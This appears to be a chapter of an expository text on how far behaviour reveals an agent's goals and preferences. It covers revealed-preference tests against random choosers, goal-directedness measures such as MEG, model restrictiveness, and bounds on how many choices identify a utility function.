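Grace's second reply assumes that an agent's preferences can differ from the ones its behaviour suggests. Some economists would say that this misunderstands the word "preferences". Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that a utility function in economics is a summary of choices. Saying that someone maximises it means that her choices fit a certain pattern and implies nothing about what goes on in her brain. On this view, evidence from psychology or brain scans can't refute an economic model, because the model makes no claims about minds or brains. The view also explains why Afriat's test needs only prices and quantities.

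The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies that economists can't do without mental states. In his view, a preference is a person's overall comparison of the alternatives, and it leads to a choice only in combination with her beliefs. For example, Romeo kills himself beside Juliet because he wrongly believes she is dead. If we inferred his preferences from his action alone, we would conclude that he prefers death to life with Juliet, when he actually prefers the opposite.

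Johanna Thoma, also a philosopher, defends the economists against this objection. She argues that it shows only that they must describe the options as the chooser understands them. Described this way, Romeo's options were to die or to live without Juliet, and his choice does reveal his preference. The economist needs some facts about Romeo's mind to describe the options, as with Sen's apple, but can still treat the preference itself as a pattern in his choices.

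Grace gives an example that favours Hausman's side. Two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the evening, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea, and neither partner will give in. Both cars stand still, but for different reasons, and the second will probably drive off eventually. Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that the difference will then appear in behaviour, so a longer record would capture it. That answer is good enough for an economist who can wait for more choices, but someone who wants to know now what the second car will do needs evidence from inside the car.

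Whichever side is right, a summary of past choices is not yet a goal. A function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent did summarises its behaviour perfectly. A utility function is useful if it describes a lot of behaviour concisely or predicts new behaviour correctly, and researchers have tried to measure this usefulness.

### Does a goal help to predict behaviour?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. He called this the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives some informal examples. Newton's laws explain a falling stone's curved path better than saying that the stone wants to reach the ground, which leaves the curve unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally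 simple. A mechanical description of the network inside the Go program AlphaGo would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is four words.

To make the comparison exact, they placed a moving triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. On the agent hypothesis, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some unknown chance of a wrong move at each step. On the device hypothesis, it has a fixed tendency for each combination of its last move and whatever is in front of it, as in "when facing a wall, turn right". The observer starts by thinking both hypotheses equally likely and updates on the path by Bayes' rule:

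P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis was more than 900 times as probable as the device hypothesis. A clumsy trip to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, also clearly favoured the agent hypothesis. Running in circles for 25 steps favoured the device hypothesis by more than 200 million to one, and following walls favoured it too.

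These verdicts depend on which goals the observer considers. When a path went towards one balloon and then turned away to another, the agent hypothesis did far worse than the device hypothesis with a single fixed goal, but far better once the observer allowed the goal to change along the way. The verdicts also depend on which hypotheses the observer compares. After 100 random steps, the device hypothesis had a probability of 92%, but only because the observer had no third option. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one-quarter would have predicted the path better than either hypothesis. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also points out that the tests were very simple, since Orseau and colleagues tried the method only in small grids.

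MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make random movement the baseline. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming a goal. For a utility function U, they consider each level of expected utility that the agent could reach and find the most random policy that reaches it. This covers agents of every level of skill while assuming as little as possible about them. In an MDP, these policies are softmax policies, which choose actions with probabilities that rise with their value, and the level of skill corresponds to the noise scale σ. If the agent has n actions at each step, its score is

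MEG(U) = max over σ of E[ Σₜ ( ln P_σ(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/n) ) ],

where P_σ is the softmax policy for U and the average E is over the agent's actual behaviour. The maximum includes negative values of σ, which describe an agent that steers away from utility.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let U be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best σ is about 1.44, at which the softmax policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then

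0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50,

compared with ln ½ ≈ −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. So would a mouse that always ran away from it, because the measure registers how unlikely its results are to be an accident, whether they are good or bad. Doubling the utilities changes nothing, since the best σ doubles as well.

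A constant utility function now scores zero, because it predicts only a coin toss. It is harder to exclude utility functions that just redescribe the behaviour. A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 if the proposed goal is getting the cheese, but the full 0.69 if it is ending up on the left. If the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions in enough detail, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise measuring goals over things other than the actions, such as the states of an MDP, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. The score is then evidence about goals concerning the chosen variables, so a low score may only mean that the observer left out what the agent cares about.

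It may also mean that the agent is bad at getting what it wants. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) raises this problem for behavioural measures in general, so it examines the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

A high score doesn't identify the goal either. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for an agent crossing a grid beside a cliff, and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction. The score for the agent's actual reward fell as the goal grew, because more policies would have earned that reward, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to earn it. They also used a small neural network to search for the utility function over states that gave the highest score, and that score stayed high. The agent always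 went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the reward it was optimising.

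## How often would aimless choices pass the same test?

A shopper whose purchases satisfy GARP, the consistency condition in Afriat's theorem, may have stable wants, or she may have no particular wants and have faced prices that gave her little chance to contradict herself. MacDermott and colleagues compared their mouse with a coin toss for a similar reason, and economists have compared shoppers with random choosers since the 1980s.

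### Shoppers without aims

In 1962 Gary Becker imagined consumers who spend all their money but choose at random, with every point on the budget line equally likely. As Crawford and De Rock recount, Stephen Bronars used these consumers in 1987 to measure the power of revealed preference tests. His index is the probability that a random consumer would violate GARP on the budgets that the real consumer faced, so one minus the index is the probability that a random consumer would pass.

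Take the shopper who has 5 to spend on apples and bread, at prices (1, 2) on the first day and (2, 1) on the second. If she buys a kilos of apples on the first day, she has enough left for (5 − a)/2 kilos of bread. On the second day this bundle would have cost

2a + (5 − a)/2,

which is less than 5 only if a is below 5/3. Since a can be anything from 0 to 5, a random shopper has a 1/3 chance of choosing such a bundle. By symmetry, she also has a 1/3 chance of choosing a second bundle that would have been cheaper on the first day. She violates GARP only if she does both, and the probability of that is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Random shoppers therefore pass this test eight times in nine.

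The test has some power because the two budget lines cross, so part of each line lies inside the other budget. If she had had 10 to spend on the second day, she could have afforded everything from the first day. The lines would then have met only at (5, 0), and nobody could have failed the test. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, note that real changes in income and relative prices seldom make budget lines cross, so market data give weak tests.

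Two budgets for two goods can never give a strong test, wherever the budget lines cross. Let f be the share of the first line that lies inside the second budget. If a shopper bought the bundle where the lines cross, she would spend a share f of her money on apples on the first day and 1 − f on bread. The share of the second line inside the first budget equals the share of her money that she would spend on the same bread on the second day. This is less than 1 − f, because bread is cheaper relative to her budget on that day. The power is the product of the two line shares, so it is below f(1 − f), which is never more than 1/4.

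More observations help a great deal. Suppose she faces each of the original two budgets k times and chooses afresh each time. She now violates GARP if at least one purchase from each budget falls in the wrong third of the line, which has probability

(1 − (2/3)ᵏ)².

The chance that aimless choices fail the test is 31% after two rounds, 75% after five and 97% after ten. Adding new budgets instead of repeating old ones also creates new crossings between budgets and, with three or more goods, allows longer chains of comparisons.

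Aimless choices can still pass the test when they are averaged. At any prices, a large crowd of Becker's consumers spends half its money on each good. Those purchases would also maximise the utility function a × b, where a is the amount of apples and b the amount of bread, so the crowd's average purchases satisfy GARP on any number of budgets. A researcher who tested only the average would find consistent choices, even though each consumer chose aimlessly.

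### Subtracting the lucky passes

Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991 that a theory should get credit for the observations it fits, less the share of all possible observations that it would have fitted:

predictive success = pass rate − share of possible behaviours that pass.

A theory that allows everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that allows nothing scores 0 − 0 = 0. A theory that is always right while allowing only a tiny part of what could happen scores close to 1. A negative score means that real people pass less often than random choices would. If every point on a budget line counts equally, the share to subtract is one minus Bronars' index, so the score can't exceed the power of the test. In the apples and bread example, the score would be only 1/9 even if every real shopper passed.

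In *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) applied this measure to household spending data from a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. They wanted to know whether a high pass rate was a success for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". A high proportion of the households passed, which on its own would have looked like strong support for utility maximisation, but their budgets made the test so easy to pass that the predictive success was small.

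Selten's score also helps to choose between theories when one includes the others. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) studied how people make several choices at once, such as buying food at two shops. A "broad" shopper cares about the combined contents of her bags. A "narrow" shopper picks the best bag at each shop as though the other shop didn't exist. A third theory gives some weight to each way of thinking. Since the weight can be all or nothing, this theory fits everyone who fits either of the first two, and the fewest subjects failed its test. But when the paper used Selten's score to find the best theory for each person, narrow choice was best for 73% of them, broad choice for 14% and the mixture for 5%.

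Subtraction is one of several ways to weigh fit against permissiveness. Selten derived it from a set of axioms, and Crawford and De Rock note that other axioms would lead to other formulas.

### Giving and gambling

In laboratory experiments, researchers can choose budgets that cross. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked whether generosity fits a utility function. They had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student. The rates varied between decisions. In one, a token was worth three points if kept and one if given away, and in another the reverse. Each point was worth ten cents. The two students' earnings correspond to apples and bread, and the rates to prices.

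Students in the first four sessions made eight such decisions, and random choosers would have violated GARP on these budgets 78.1% of the time. Andreoni and Miller then added a session with eleven decisions, which raised that figure to 94.7%. Only 18 students violated any of the consistency axioms, and for 14 of those a tiny change in their choices would have removed every GARP violation. Three scored below 0.95 on Afriat's efficiency index, which measures wasted money.

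Their figures give a Selten score of roughly 0.69 for the students with eight decisions, about 91% of whom passed. With eleven decisions, the pass rate fell to about 86%, but the score rose to roughly 0.81 because so few random choosers would have passed the harder test.

The choices also fitted some simple utility functions. Forty students always kept everything, 25 always equalised the two payoffs, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more points from it. So the students were consistent but had quite different goals, and a pass on its own doesn't show which goal a student had.

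Earlier experiments varied widely in power. Andreoni and Miller report that Cox found support for utility maximisation with three goods and seven budgets, a test with a power of only 0.49. Mattei used eight goods and twenty budgets, which raised the power to 0.99, and found that between 30% and 50% of subjects violated GARP. These results need not conflict, since a random chooser would have passed Cox's test about half the time.

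Choi and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on risk with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions online. For each decision, the computer drew a random budget line, and the person chose a combination of points in a blue and a red account from that line. Only one account would pay, and each was equally likely to be chosen, so people could play safe by splitting the points evenly or gamble by favouring the account where points were cheaper.

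Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 random choosers on budgets of this kind, and every one of them violated GARP. Among the real people, 269 (22.8%) had no violations. That gives a Selten score of only 0.23, well below the students' score, but with 25 decisions a single slip is enough to fail. The efficiency index, which is more informative here, averaged 0.881 for the real people and 0.659 for the simulated ones. More than half of the real people scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones. Counting any score above 0.925 as a pass roughly doubles the Selten score, to at least 0.45.

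Households also had 15–19% more wealth, after allowing for income and household structure, when the person mainly responsible for their finances scored one standard deviation higher for consistency in the experiment. The association was less certain with a stricter index devised by Varian, reaching significance only at the 10% level. It doesn't show that inconsistency makes people poorer, since care or skill with numbers could improve both consistency and wealth. But random choosers' scores would have had no relation to their wealth, so the consistency score must reflect something lasting about people.

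### Random in what way?

People don't shop by picking points on a budget line at random, so it is easy to do better than Becker's consumers. Andreoni and Miller therefore tried a second benchmark. They bootstrapped 50,000 synthetic students, drawing each decision from the choices that real students had made on that budget. The test's power fell only slightly for eight decisions, from 78.1% to 76.4%, but for eleven it fell from 94.7% to 85.7%. Selten's score for the eleven-decision session would then fall from about 0.81 to about 0.72.

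Bootstrapping can make a test look worthless when the shoppers share an aim. Suppose that everyone in the apples and bread example buys at least 5/3 kilos of whichever food is cheaper that day. Any mixture of their choices then satisfies GARP, so the bootstrapped power is zero. But the shoppers may be buying the cheaper food because they want more to eat, and synthetic shoppers built from their choices would then reflect that aim. The bootstrapped benchmark is better for testing whether each person has steady tastes of her own, beyond what the group has in common.

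Habits are harder to rule out. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, a student who passed half of her tokens every time, without reading the rates, would have satisfied GARP on any set of budgets, because her choices maximise the product of the two students' payoffs. The test therefore has no power against this habit. Arguably she does have a goal in the as-if sense that Afriat's theorem uses, but finding out whether she cares about the other student would take different evidence, such as whether she still passes half when nobody receives the tokens.

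A person who always puts all her points in the blue account satisfies GARP, because she acts as if she wanted only blue points. Choi and colleagues found a way to detect this habit. Both accounts are equally likely to pay, so the habit can be as bad a bet as the overpriced heads ticket in the second section, for example if she takes 50 blue points when she could have had 100 red ones.

Someone who doesn't care about the colours should make the mirror-image choice if the colours swap, so Choi and colleagues added the mirror image of every decision to each person's record. In this example, the added decision is to take 50 red points when 100 blue ones were available. Each choice lies strictly inside the budget line for the other, which violates GARP and lowers her index to 0.5. Twenty-nine people had chosen the same end of the line almost every time. Across the whole sample, the number with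 no violations dropped from 269 to 24, and the average index from 0.881 to 0.733. Part of the drop comes from doubling the number of observations, which makes the test harder for everyone.

Another benchmark is a person who has a goal but makes mistakes. Choi and colleagues simulated people who maximise the sum of the logarithms of the two accounts, with softmax errors. When the noise scale σ is very large, the simulated people choose uniformly at random, and as σ shrinks they approach perfect consistency. The real participants' scores fell between these extremes. We can use this comparison to estimate how noisy their choices were, but only if they had roughly the assumed utility function.

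Some researchers avoid having to choose a rule for generating aimless choices. Crawford and De Rock describe the Afriat Power Index, which measures how much the budgets would have to change before purchases that pass the test violated it. The shopper who bought (3, 1) and then (1, 3) spent 5 each day, when the other bundle cost 7. Her budgets would have to grow by 40% before her choices violated the test, so her pass is not very informative.

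Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how many observations it takes to detect a departure of a given size from utility maximisation. They assume that purchases change smoothly with prices and income, at no more than a known rate. Given enough randomly drawn budgets, any smooth rule that fits a shopper's purchases must then be close to her actual rule, even at prices nobody observed. If her actual rule is far from every utility maximiser's, no utility function will fit her purchases.

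With four goods, halving the size of the departure one wants to detect multiplies the number of observations needed to guarantee detection by more than a hundred. In simulations with four goods, the plain test of utility maximisation needed large samples to detect small departures 90% of the time, while a test of expected utility, a more specific theory, needed only modest samples. Gauthier and colleagues present their results mainly as showing what is possible, because analysts rarely know how smoothly people's purchases change.

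### Fitting made-up data

Counting passes works for GARP because a computer can check any list of purchases exactly. For many models nobody knows which data they fit exactly, and real data are too noisy to fit most models perfectly anyway. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, propose a measure that needs only approximate fit. The researcher first decides what any believable data would have in common, such as that people prefer more money to less. A computer then generates random data sets with that property and finds the parameters that bring the model closest to each one. Restrictiveness is the average of

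(smallest error the model can achieve) / (error of a simple baseline),

where the baseline is a special case of the model with nothing to adjust, such as a prediction that people choose every action equally often. A model that fits all the made-up data perfectly scores 0, and one that never improves on the baseline scores 1. The same ratio for real data, subtracted from 1, is the model's completeness. A good model has high values of both, because it fits what people do and little else.

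Fudenberg and colleagues tried this on prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles in which they can distort probabilities and treat gains differently from losses. They used the model to predict the average sure sum people would accept in place of each of 50 two-prize lotteries. With only three parameters, the model was nearly complete. But it also fitted made-up sums quite well, so its success with the real ones is less impressive than it looks. A version with only the two parameters for distorting probabilities did almost as well on the real data and was substantially more restrictive.

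By contrast, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model of how people play unfamiliar games fitted most made-up patterns of play badly across 466 games, and the real pattern much better. This model assumes that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. An even simpler model, in which everyone responds with some error as if their opponent moved at random, was more restrictive and more accurate. Counting parameters would not have revealed how flexible these models were.

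We can run the same check on a class of reward functions. The car owner from the first section keeps or replaces her car in each of two states, so she has four deterministic policies. If the reward can depend on both the state and the action, a reward function can fit any of these policies by rewarding the actions it takes, so this class has a restrictiveness of 0.

If the reward depends only on which car she has, and she isn't indifferent, it fits only two policies, always replacing and always keeping. For each of the other two policies, the best such reward predicts the wrong action in one of the two states, which is no better than tossing a coin. The four ratios are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the restrictiveness is 0.5. That restrictiveness would be a merit only if car owners behaved as this class of rewards predicts, and the class rules out the ordinary policy of replacing only worn cars.

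Nobody can list the policies that a reward function with millions of parameters would fit, but researchers can test how flexible it is by training it on invented behaviour. For the route-preference function in Google Maps, the invented drivers might reach their destinations without going in circles, but otherwise follow arbitrary rules, such as preferring streets with short names. If the function fitted them as well as it fits real drivers, its fit to real drivers would be weak evidence about what real drivers want. The choice of invented drivers matters as much as the choice of random shoppers does for GARP. Drivers who turned at random at every junction would be hard for any reward function to predict, so using them would make almost any class of reward functions look restrictive.

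Testing the function on new trips doesn't replace this check. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that predictive tests on held-out data tend to favour more flexible models as the data grow. Even if a driver follows an arbitrary rule, a sufficiently flexible reward function fitted to enough of her trips will predict her choices.

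## When a utility function fits, how closely do the choices pin it down?

Even after a theory has passed a demanding test, many different utility functions may fit the choices. The simplest way to measure how far a choice narrows them down is to count. A woman who is never indifferent can rank five drinks in 120 ways. If an observer sees which one she picks when all five are on the menu, only the 24 rankings with that drink at the top still fit. We can express this in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. The full ranking is worth log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, and this one choice supplies log₂ 5, or about 2.3 of them. (This treats all 120 rankings as equally likely to begin with.)

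A choice between two drinks supplies at most one bit, so working out the ranking from pairs takes at least seven choices. Each choice from a pair can either narrow down the ranking or test whether there is one, but not both. If she has chosen tea over coffee and coffee over cocoa, every remaining ranking puts tea above cocoa, so the observer learns nothing new about her ranking from seeing her choose tea over cocoa. But that is the only one of the three choices that could have shown that she has no ranking.

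Predicting her choices doesn't always require the full ranking. Five drinks make 26 menus with at least two options. Knowing her favourite gives the observer only a third of the bits needed to specify the full ranking, but it lets him predict her choice from the 15 menus that include that drink.

### Bounds from a few purchases

Infinitely many rankings can fit shopping data, so instead of counting them we can ask which comparisons the purchases settle. The shopper in our example bought (3, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 3) at prices (2, 1), with apples listed first and bread second. As we saw, Afriat's inequalities allow her to prefer either bundle or be indifferent, so her purchases don't show which one she prefers.

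They do settle some less obvious questions. If she doesn't dislike mixtures, she must like (2, 2) at least as much as (0, 2.5), even though (2, 2) contains less bread and she couldn't afford it on either day. She could have bought (0, 2.5) on both days, so both of her actual purchases are at least as good as that. Since (2, 2) is halfway between those purchases, it is at least as good as the worse one, whichever that is, and therefore at least as good as (0, 2.5).

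Varian made this kind of reasoning systematic. For any bundle, even one the shopper never bought, we can find the bundles that must be at least as good and the bundles that can't be better. An indifference curve joins bundles that she likes equally, and any curve through that bundle that fits her purchases must pass between these two sets. Crawford and De Rock note that the sets can be far apart when there are few purchases, and that they close in on a single curve as the data become dense. In the example they are still far apart. Only bundles with at least as much of both foods must be at least as good as (2, 2), so (3, 1.5) could be better or worse.

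This inference depends on the proviso about mixtures, because a shopper who dislikes mixtures could have made the same two purchases and still prefer (0, 2.5) to (2, 2). Yet, by Afriat's theorem, no list of purchases at ordinary prices can refute the assumption that she likes mixtures. An assumption can therefore let an observer infer more about preferences even if it doesn't rule out any additional patterns of choice.

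The same method bounds what she will buy at new prices. Suppose both foods cost 1 and she has 4 to spend. If she bought more than 3 kilos of apples, her new bundle would have cost less than 5 on the first day, when she chose (3, 1) instead. But she could also afford (3, 1) now, so she would violate GARP. By the same argument, she can't buy more than 3 kilos of bread. So she must buy between 1 and 3 kilos of apples, which is half of her budget line.

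This forecast can be very precise even when we don't know how she ranks the two original bundles. Suppose she had bought (2.1, 1.9) on the first day and (1.9, 2.1) on the second, spending 5.9 each time. Each bundle would have cost 6.1 on the other day, more than she spent, so we still can't tell which she prefers. But at equal prices she must now buy between 1.9 and 2.1 kilos of apples, a range that covers a twentieth of the budget line. The utility functions that fit her choices can rank the two bundles either way, but they all predict nearly the same purchase. The forecast is also a demanding test, since a shopper choosing at random would satisfy it only one time in twenty.

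### One function or the whole set?

An observer who wants a single utility function can get one by assuming its form. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) does this with PEARL, an algorithm that combines revealed preference with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Given a guess at the shopper's utility function, PEARL computes the cheapest bundle that would give her as much utility as the one she bought. If the guess is right, that bundle costs exactly what she spent, so PEARL adjusts the guess to reduce the difference between the two amounts. In simulations where Grześkiewicz knew the form of the utility function, PEARL recovered its true parameters.

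The form can contribute a great deal to the answer. Suppose we assume that the original shopper's utility is

w aʳ + (1 − w) bʳ,

where a and b are her amounts of apples and bread, and w and r are unknown numbers between 0 and 1. Only one pair of numbers fits her two purchases, w = 0.5 and r ≈ 0.37. It follows that she likes (3, 1) and (1, 3) exactly equally, and that she will buy exactly (2, 2) at equal prices. Her purchases alone imply neither conclusion.

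Krishnamurthy argues for keeping the whole set of utility functions that fit. Any increasing transformation of a fitting function also fits, so he thinks a single best estimate is not useful, whereas the set gives a range of predictions. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) developed this approach for the radar and drone from the second section. The "prices" are numbers that describe how erratically the drone moves, and the "purchases" describe how the radar adapts its signal, which changes the noise in its measurements. A radar's budget is harder to see than a shopper's, so they derived one from the errors in its tracking.

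The drone's operator can choose the prices, unlike someone studying old shopping receipts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use this freedom to plan manoeuvres that make the test more reliable when measurements are noisy. But they assume the radar responds as well as it can. They acknowledge that a radar might deliberately respond badly to confuse the observer if it detects the probing, and Krishnamurthy's later monograph considers how to design a sensor that hides its utility function in this way. An observer who takes such a radar's responses at face value could calculate a valid set of utility functions that doesn't include the real one.

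### Unlimited purchases

Now suppose an observer knows what a shopper would buy at every combination of prices and income. Finding a utility function that produces these purchases is called the integrability problem. Let fᵢ be the amount of good i that she buys, pⱼ the price of good j and m her income. The solution uses the Slutsky matrix, whose entries are

sᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂pⱼ + fⱼ ∂fᵢ/∂m.

Each entry of a shopper's Slutsky matrix measures how her purchases of good i change when good j becomes slightly more expensive and she receives just enough extra money to afford her old bundle. Hosoya (2022) shows in *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* that if she spends all her income and her purchases change at a limited rate as prices and income change, some preference explains her purchases if and only if this matrix is symmetric and negative semi-definite almost everywhere. Symmetry means that, after compensation,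 the price of bread affects purchases of apples as much as the price of apples affects purchases of bread. Negative semi-definiteness implies, among other things, that a compensated rise in a good's price never makes her buy more of it.

Hosoya also shows how to calculate a bundle's utility. The calculation starts with the prices and income at which a consumer would buy the bundle. The prices then move gradually to fixed reference prices, and at each step her income changes just enough to keep her equally well off. The income she ends up with is the bundle's utility.

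For example, take a shopper who always spends half her money on each food. She buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 4) with an income of 8, and we can use (1, 1) as the reference prices. As the price of bread, p, falls, the income she needs falls at a rate equal to the amount of bread she is buying:

dm/dp = m/(2p).

This makes her income proportional to the square root of p. When p falls from 4 to 1, her income halves to 4, so (4, 1) has a utility of 4. So does (2, 2), which she buys at the reference prices with an income of 4. For any bundle (a, b), the calculation gives a utility of 2√(ab), which ranks bundles in the same order as a × b.

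The calculation may not give a unique answer if her purchases respond too sharply to income. The change in income at each step depends on what she buys, which depends on her income, and an equation of this kind can have several solutions. For example, if a quantity y starts at 0 and grows at the rate 3y^(2/3), it could stay at 0 forever or grow as the cube of time. A Lipschitz condition prevents this by requiring that a small change in income changes her purchases by no more than a fixed multiple of the income change. *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior* (Mas-Colell, 1977) gives an example, due to Lloyd Shapley, of two different preferences that lead to the same purchases at all prices and incomes. An observer could not distinguish these preferences with any amount of shopping data, but could do so by seeing her choose directly between pairs of bundles.

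A year later Mas-Colell extended the analysis to growing lists of purchases. He proved that any preferences that fit longer and longer lists converge to the true preference, provided the lists are varied enough and a Lipschitz condition on income and a further technical condition hold.

### Learning from longer and longer records

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, study convergence when the data are choices between pairs. An experimenter offers a subject one pair of options after another and, after each choice, adopts some preference that fits all the choices so far. Her estimates may not approach the subject's preference, even as the number of choices grows.

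Suppose the options are amounts of money between 0 and 1, the subject prefers more, and the experimenter never offers exactly 0. The experimenter could adopt a utility function that falls from 1 at zero to 0 just below the smallest amount offered so far, then climbs back to 1. This function fits every choice. As she offers smaller amounts, the dip moves towards zero, and in the limit her estimate implies that the subject is indifferent between nothing and any other amount. An earlier version of the work, *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018), proves that the estimates can even converge to indifference between all options, whatever the subject prefers.

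They solve the problem by restricting both the preferences and the experiment:

- If x is at least as good as y, there must be options arbitrarily close to x and y that the subject ranks strictly in that order. This property, called local strictness, generalizes local non-satiation.
- The limit of any sequence of permitted preferences must also be permitted. This excludes the utility functions with the moving dip.
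- The options offered must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the experimenter must eventually offer every pair of them.

Any preferences that fit the choices then converge to the same one. For bundles of goods, it is enough to assume that preferences are continuous and that more of every good is strictly better. The 2018 version shows that, as the experiment continues, either the choices eventually fit no such preference, which refutes the theory, or the set of preferences that fit them shrinks towards a single one.

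*Exact inference from finite market data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2022) proves that if a shopper's preferences are smooth and her purchases eventually cover all the possibilities densely, finitely many purchases reveal which of two bundles she prefers, unless she is indifferent. But an observer can't say in advance how many purchases it will take to rank a given pair, and after any fixed number, some pairs will remain unranked. Prediction is easier, because a large enough number of purchases determines, to any chosen accuracy, what she would buy at all prices within a bounded range.

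### How many choices are enough to predict?

When there are finitely many rankings, we can calculate a sufficient number. Ten options have about 3.6 million strict rankings and make 1,013 menus of two or more. Suppose an observer draws menus at random, sees what someone with a strict ranking chooses from each, and adopts any ranking that fits. A ranking that gives the wrong answer for more than a tenth of the menus has less than a 0.9 chance of fitting each new choice, so it fits m choices with probability below 0.9ᵐ. The chance that any of these bad rankings still fits is below

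3.6 million × 0.9ᵐ,

which drops below 5% when m reaches 172. After 172 choices, the observer can be 95% confident that any ranking that fits will correctly predict her choice from at least 90% of the menus. The required number rises with the logarithm of the number of rankings, so it rises with the number of bits. The guarantee applies to menus drawn in the same way as the ones observed. If the observer only ever drew menus of hot drinks, it would say nothing about cold ones.

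For infinite classes of preferences, learning theorists replace the count with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of pairwise choices for which the class allows every combination of answers. In one such class, a person values next year's money at β times this year's, with β between 0 and 1. She gives up 10 now for 12 next year if β is above 0.83, and for 15 if β is above 0.67. She might accept both offers, neither, or only the second, but she can't accept only the first. Any two choices between payments now and next year rule out at least one combination, so this class has a VC dimension of 1. A finite dimension guarantees that some fixed number of random choices is enough for accurate prediction, and classes with a higher dimension need more.

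Basu and Echenique calculated this dimension for several standard models of choice under uncertainty. Chambers and colleagues report that it is finite for expected utility, among others. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) uses the same method to show that a broad class of preferences over payments on T dates has a dimension of at most T + 1. For narrower classes, the weights on the dates are polynomials in an unknown number, as in exponential discounting, where they are 1, β, β² and so on. The bound then grows only with the logarithm of the polynomials' degree. If an assumption about how people discount is right, it can therefore make the data needed grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of dates instead of the number itself.

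Beigman and Vohra asked the same question about shoppers in 2006. They found, according to Kübler and colleagues, that no fixed number of purchases guarantees good predictions if preferences are only assumed to be increasing and convex, because such preferences can produce too many different demand functions. With a Lipschitz condition, a fixed number is enough. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012) covers the special case in which utility is a weighted sum of n goods. It gives an algorithm that needs roughly n² purchases for a given accuracy and shows that any method needs at least about n.

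Gauthier and colleagues point out that Beigman and Vohra's proof doesn't use the fact that the purchases come from a utility maximizer. It relies only on smoothness, so it would work equally well for a shopper with no consistent wants whose purchases change gradually with prices. Accurate predictions at new prices are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that the observer has found what a shopper wants.

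### Rankings and strengths

So far the observer has learned only how the person orders the options. Even a complete ranking or demand function doesn't show whether she prefers tea to coffee by a little or a lot, and neither did the ten mornings of tea in the first section. Her mistakes might give some evidence of how strong her preference is, but in this case she makes no mistakes.

Choices between lotteries can reveal more. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a few axioms acts as if she maximizes expected utility. Suppose she ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa. Give tea a utility of 1 and cocoa a utility of 0, and offer her a choice between coffee for certain and a lottery that gives tea with probability p and cocoa otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.6, the utility of coffee must be

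0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The values 1 and 0 were arbitrary, so her utility function is fixed only up to a positive affine change, which means multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. These changes preserve the ratios between steps in utility, so in every utility function that fits, the step from cocoa to coffee is one and a half times the step from coffee to tea. Other increasing transformations no longer work. For example, squaring the utilities would give coffee 0.36, and she would then prefer the lottery.

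An observer can find the 0.6 without asking her when she is indifferent. If she prefers coffee to the lottery with p = 0.5, coffee's utility is at least 0.5, so the observer tries 0.75 next and keeps halving the range. Ten choices locate the utility to within a thousandth. Choices between drinks she is sure to get, however many, would show only that it is between 0 and 1. For lotteries over money whose odds depend on which state of the world occurs, *Recovering utility* also proves that utilities estimated from longer and longer records of choices converge to the true ones. This requires that the preferences be continuous, never rank a better lottery below a worse one, and match every observed choice, including indifference. The observer must also write all the utilities in one standard form.

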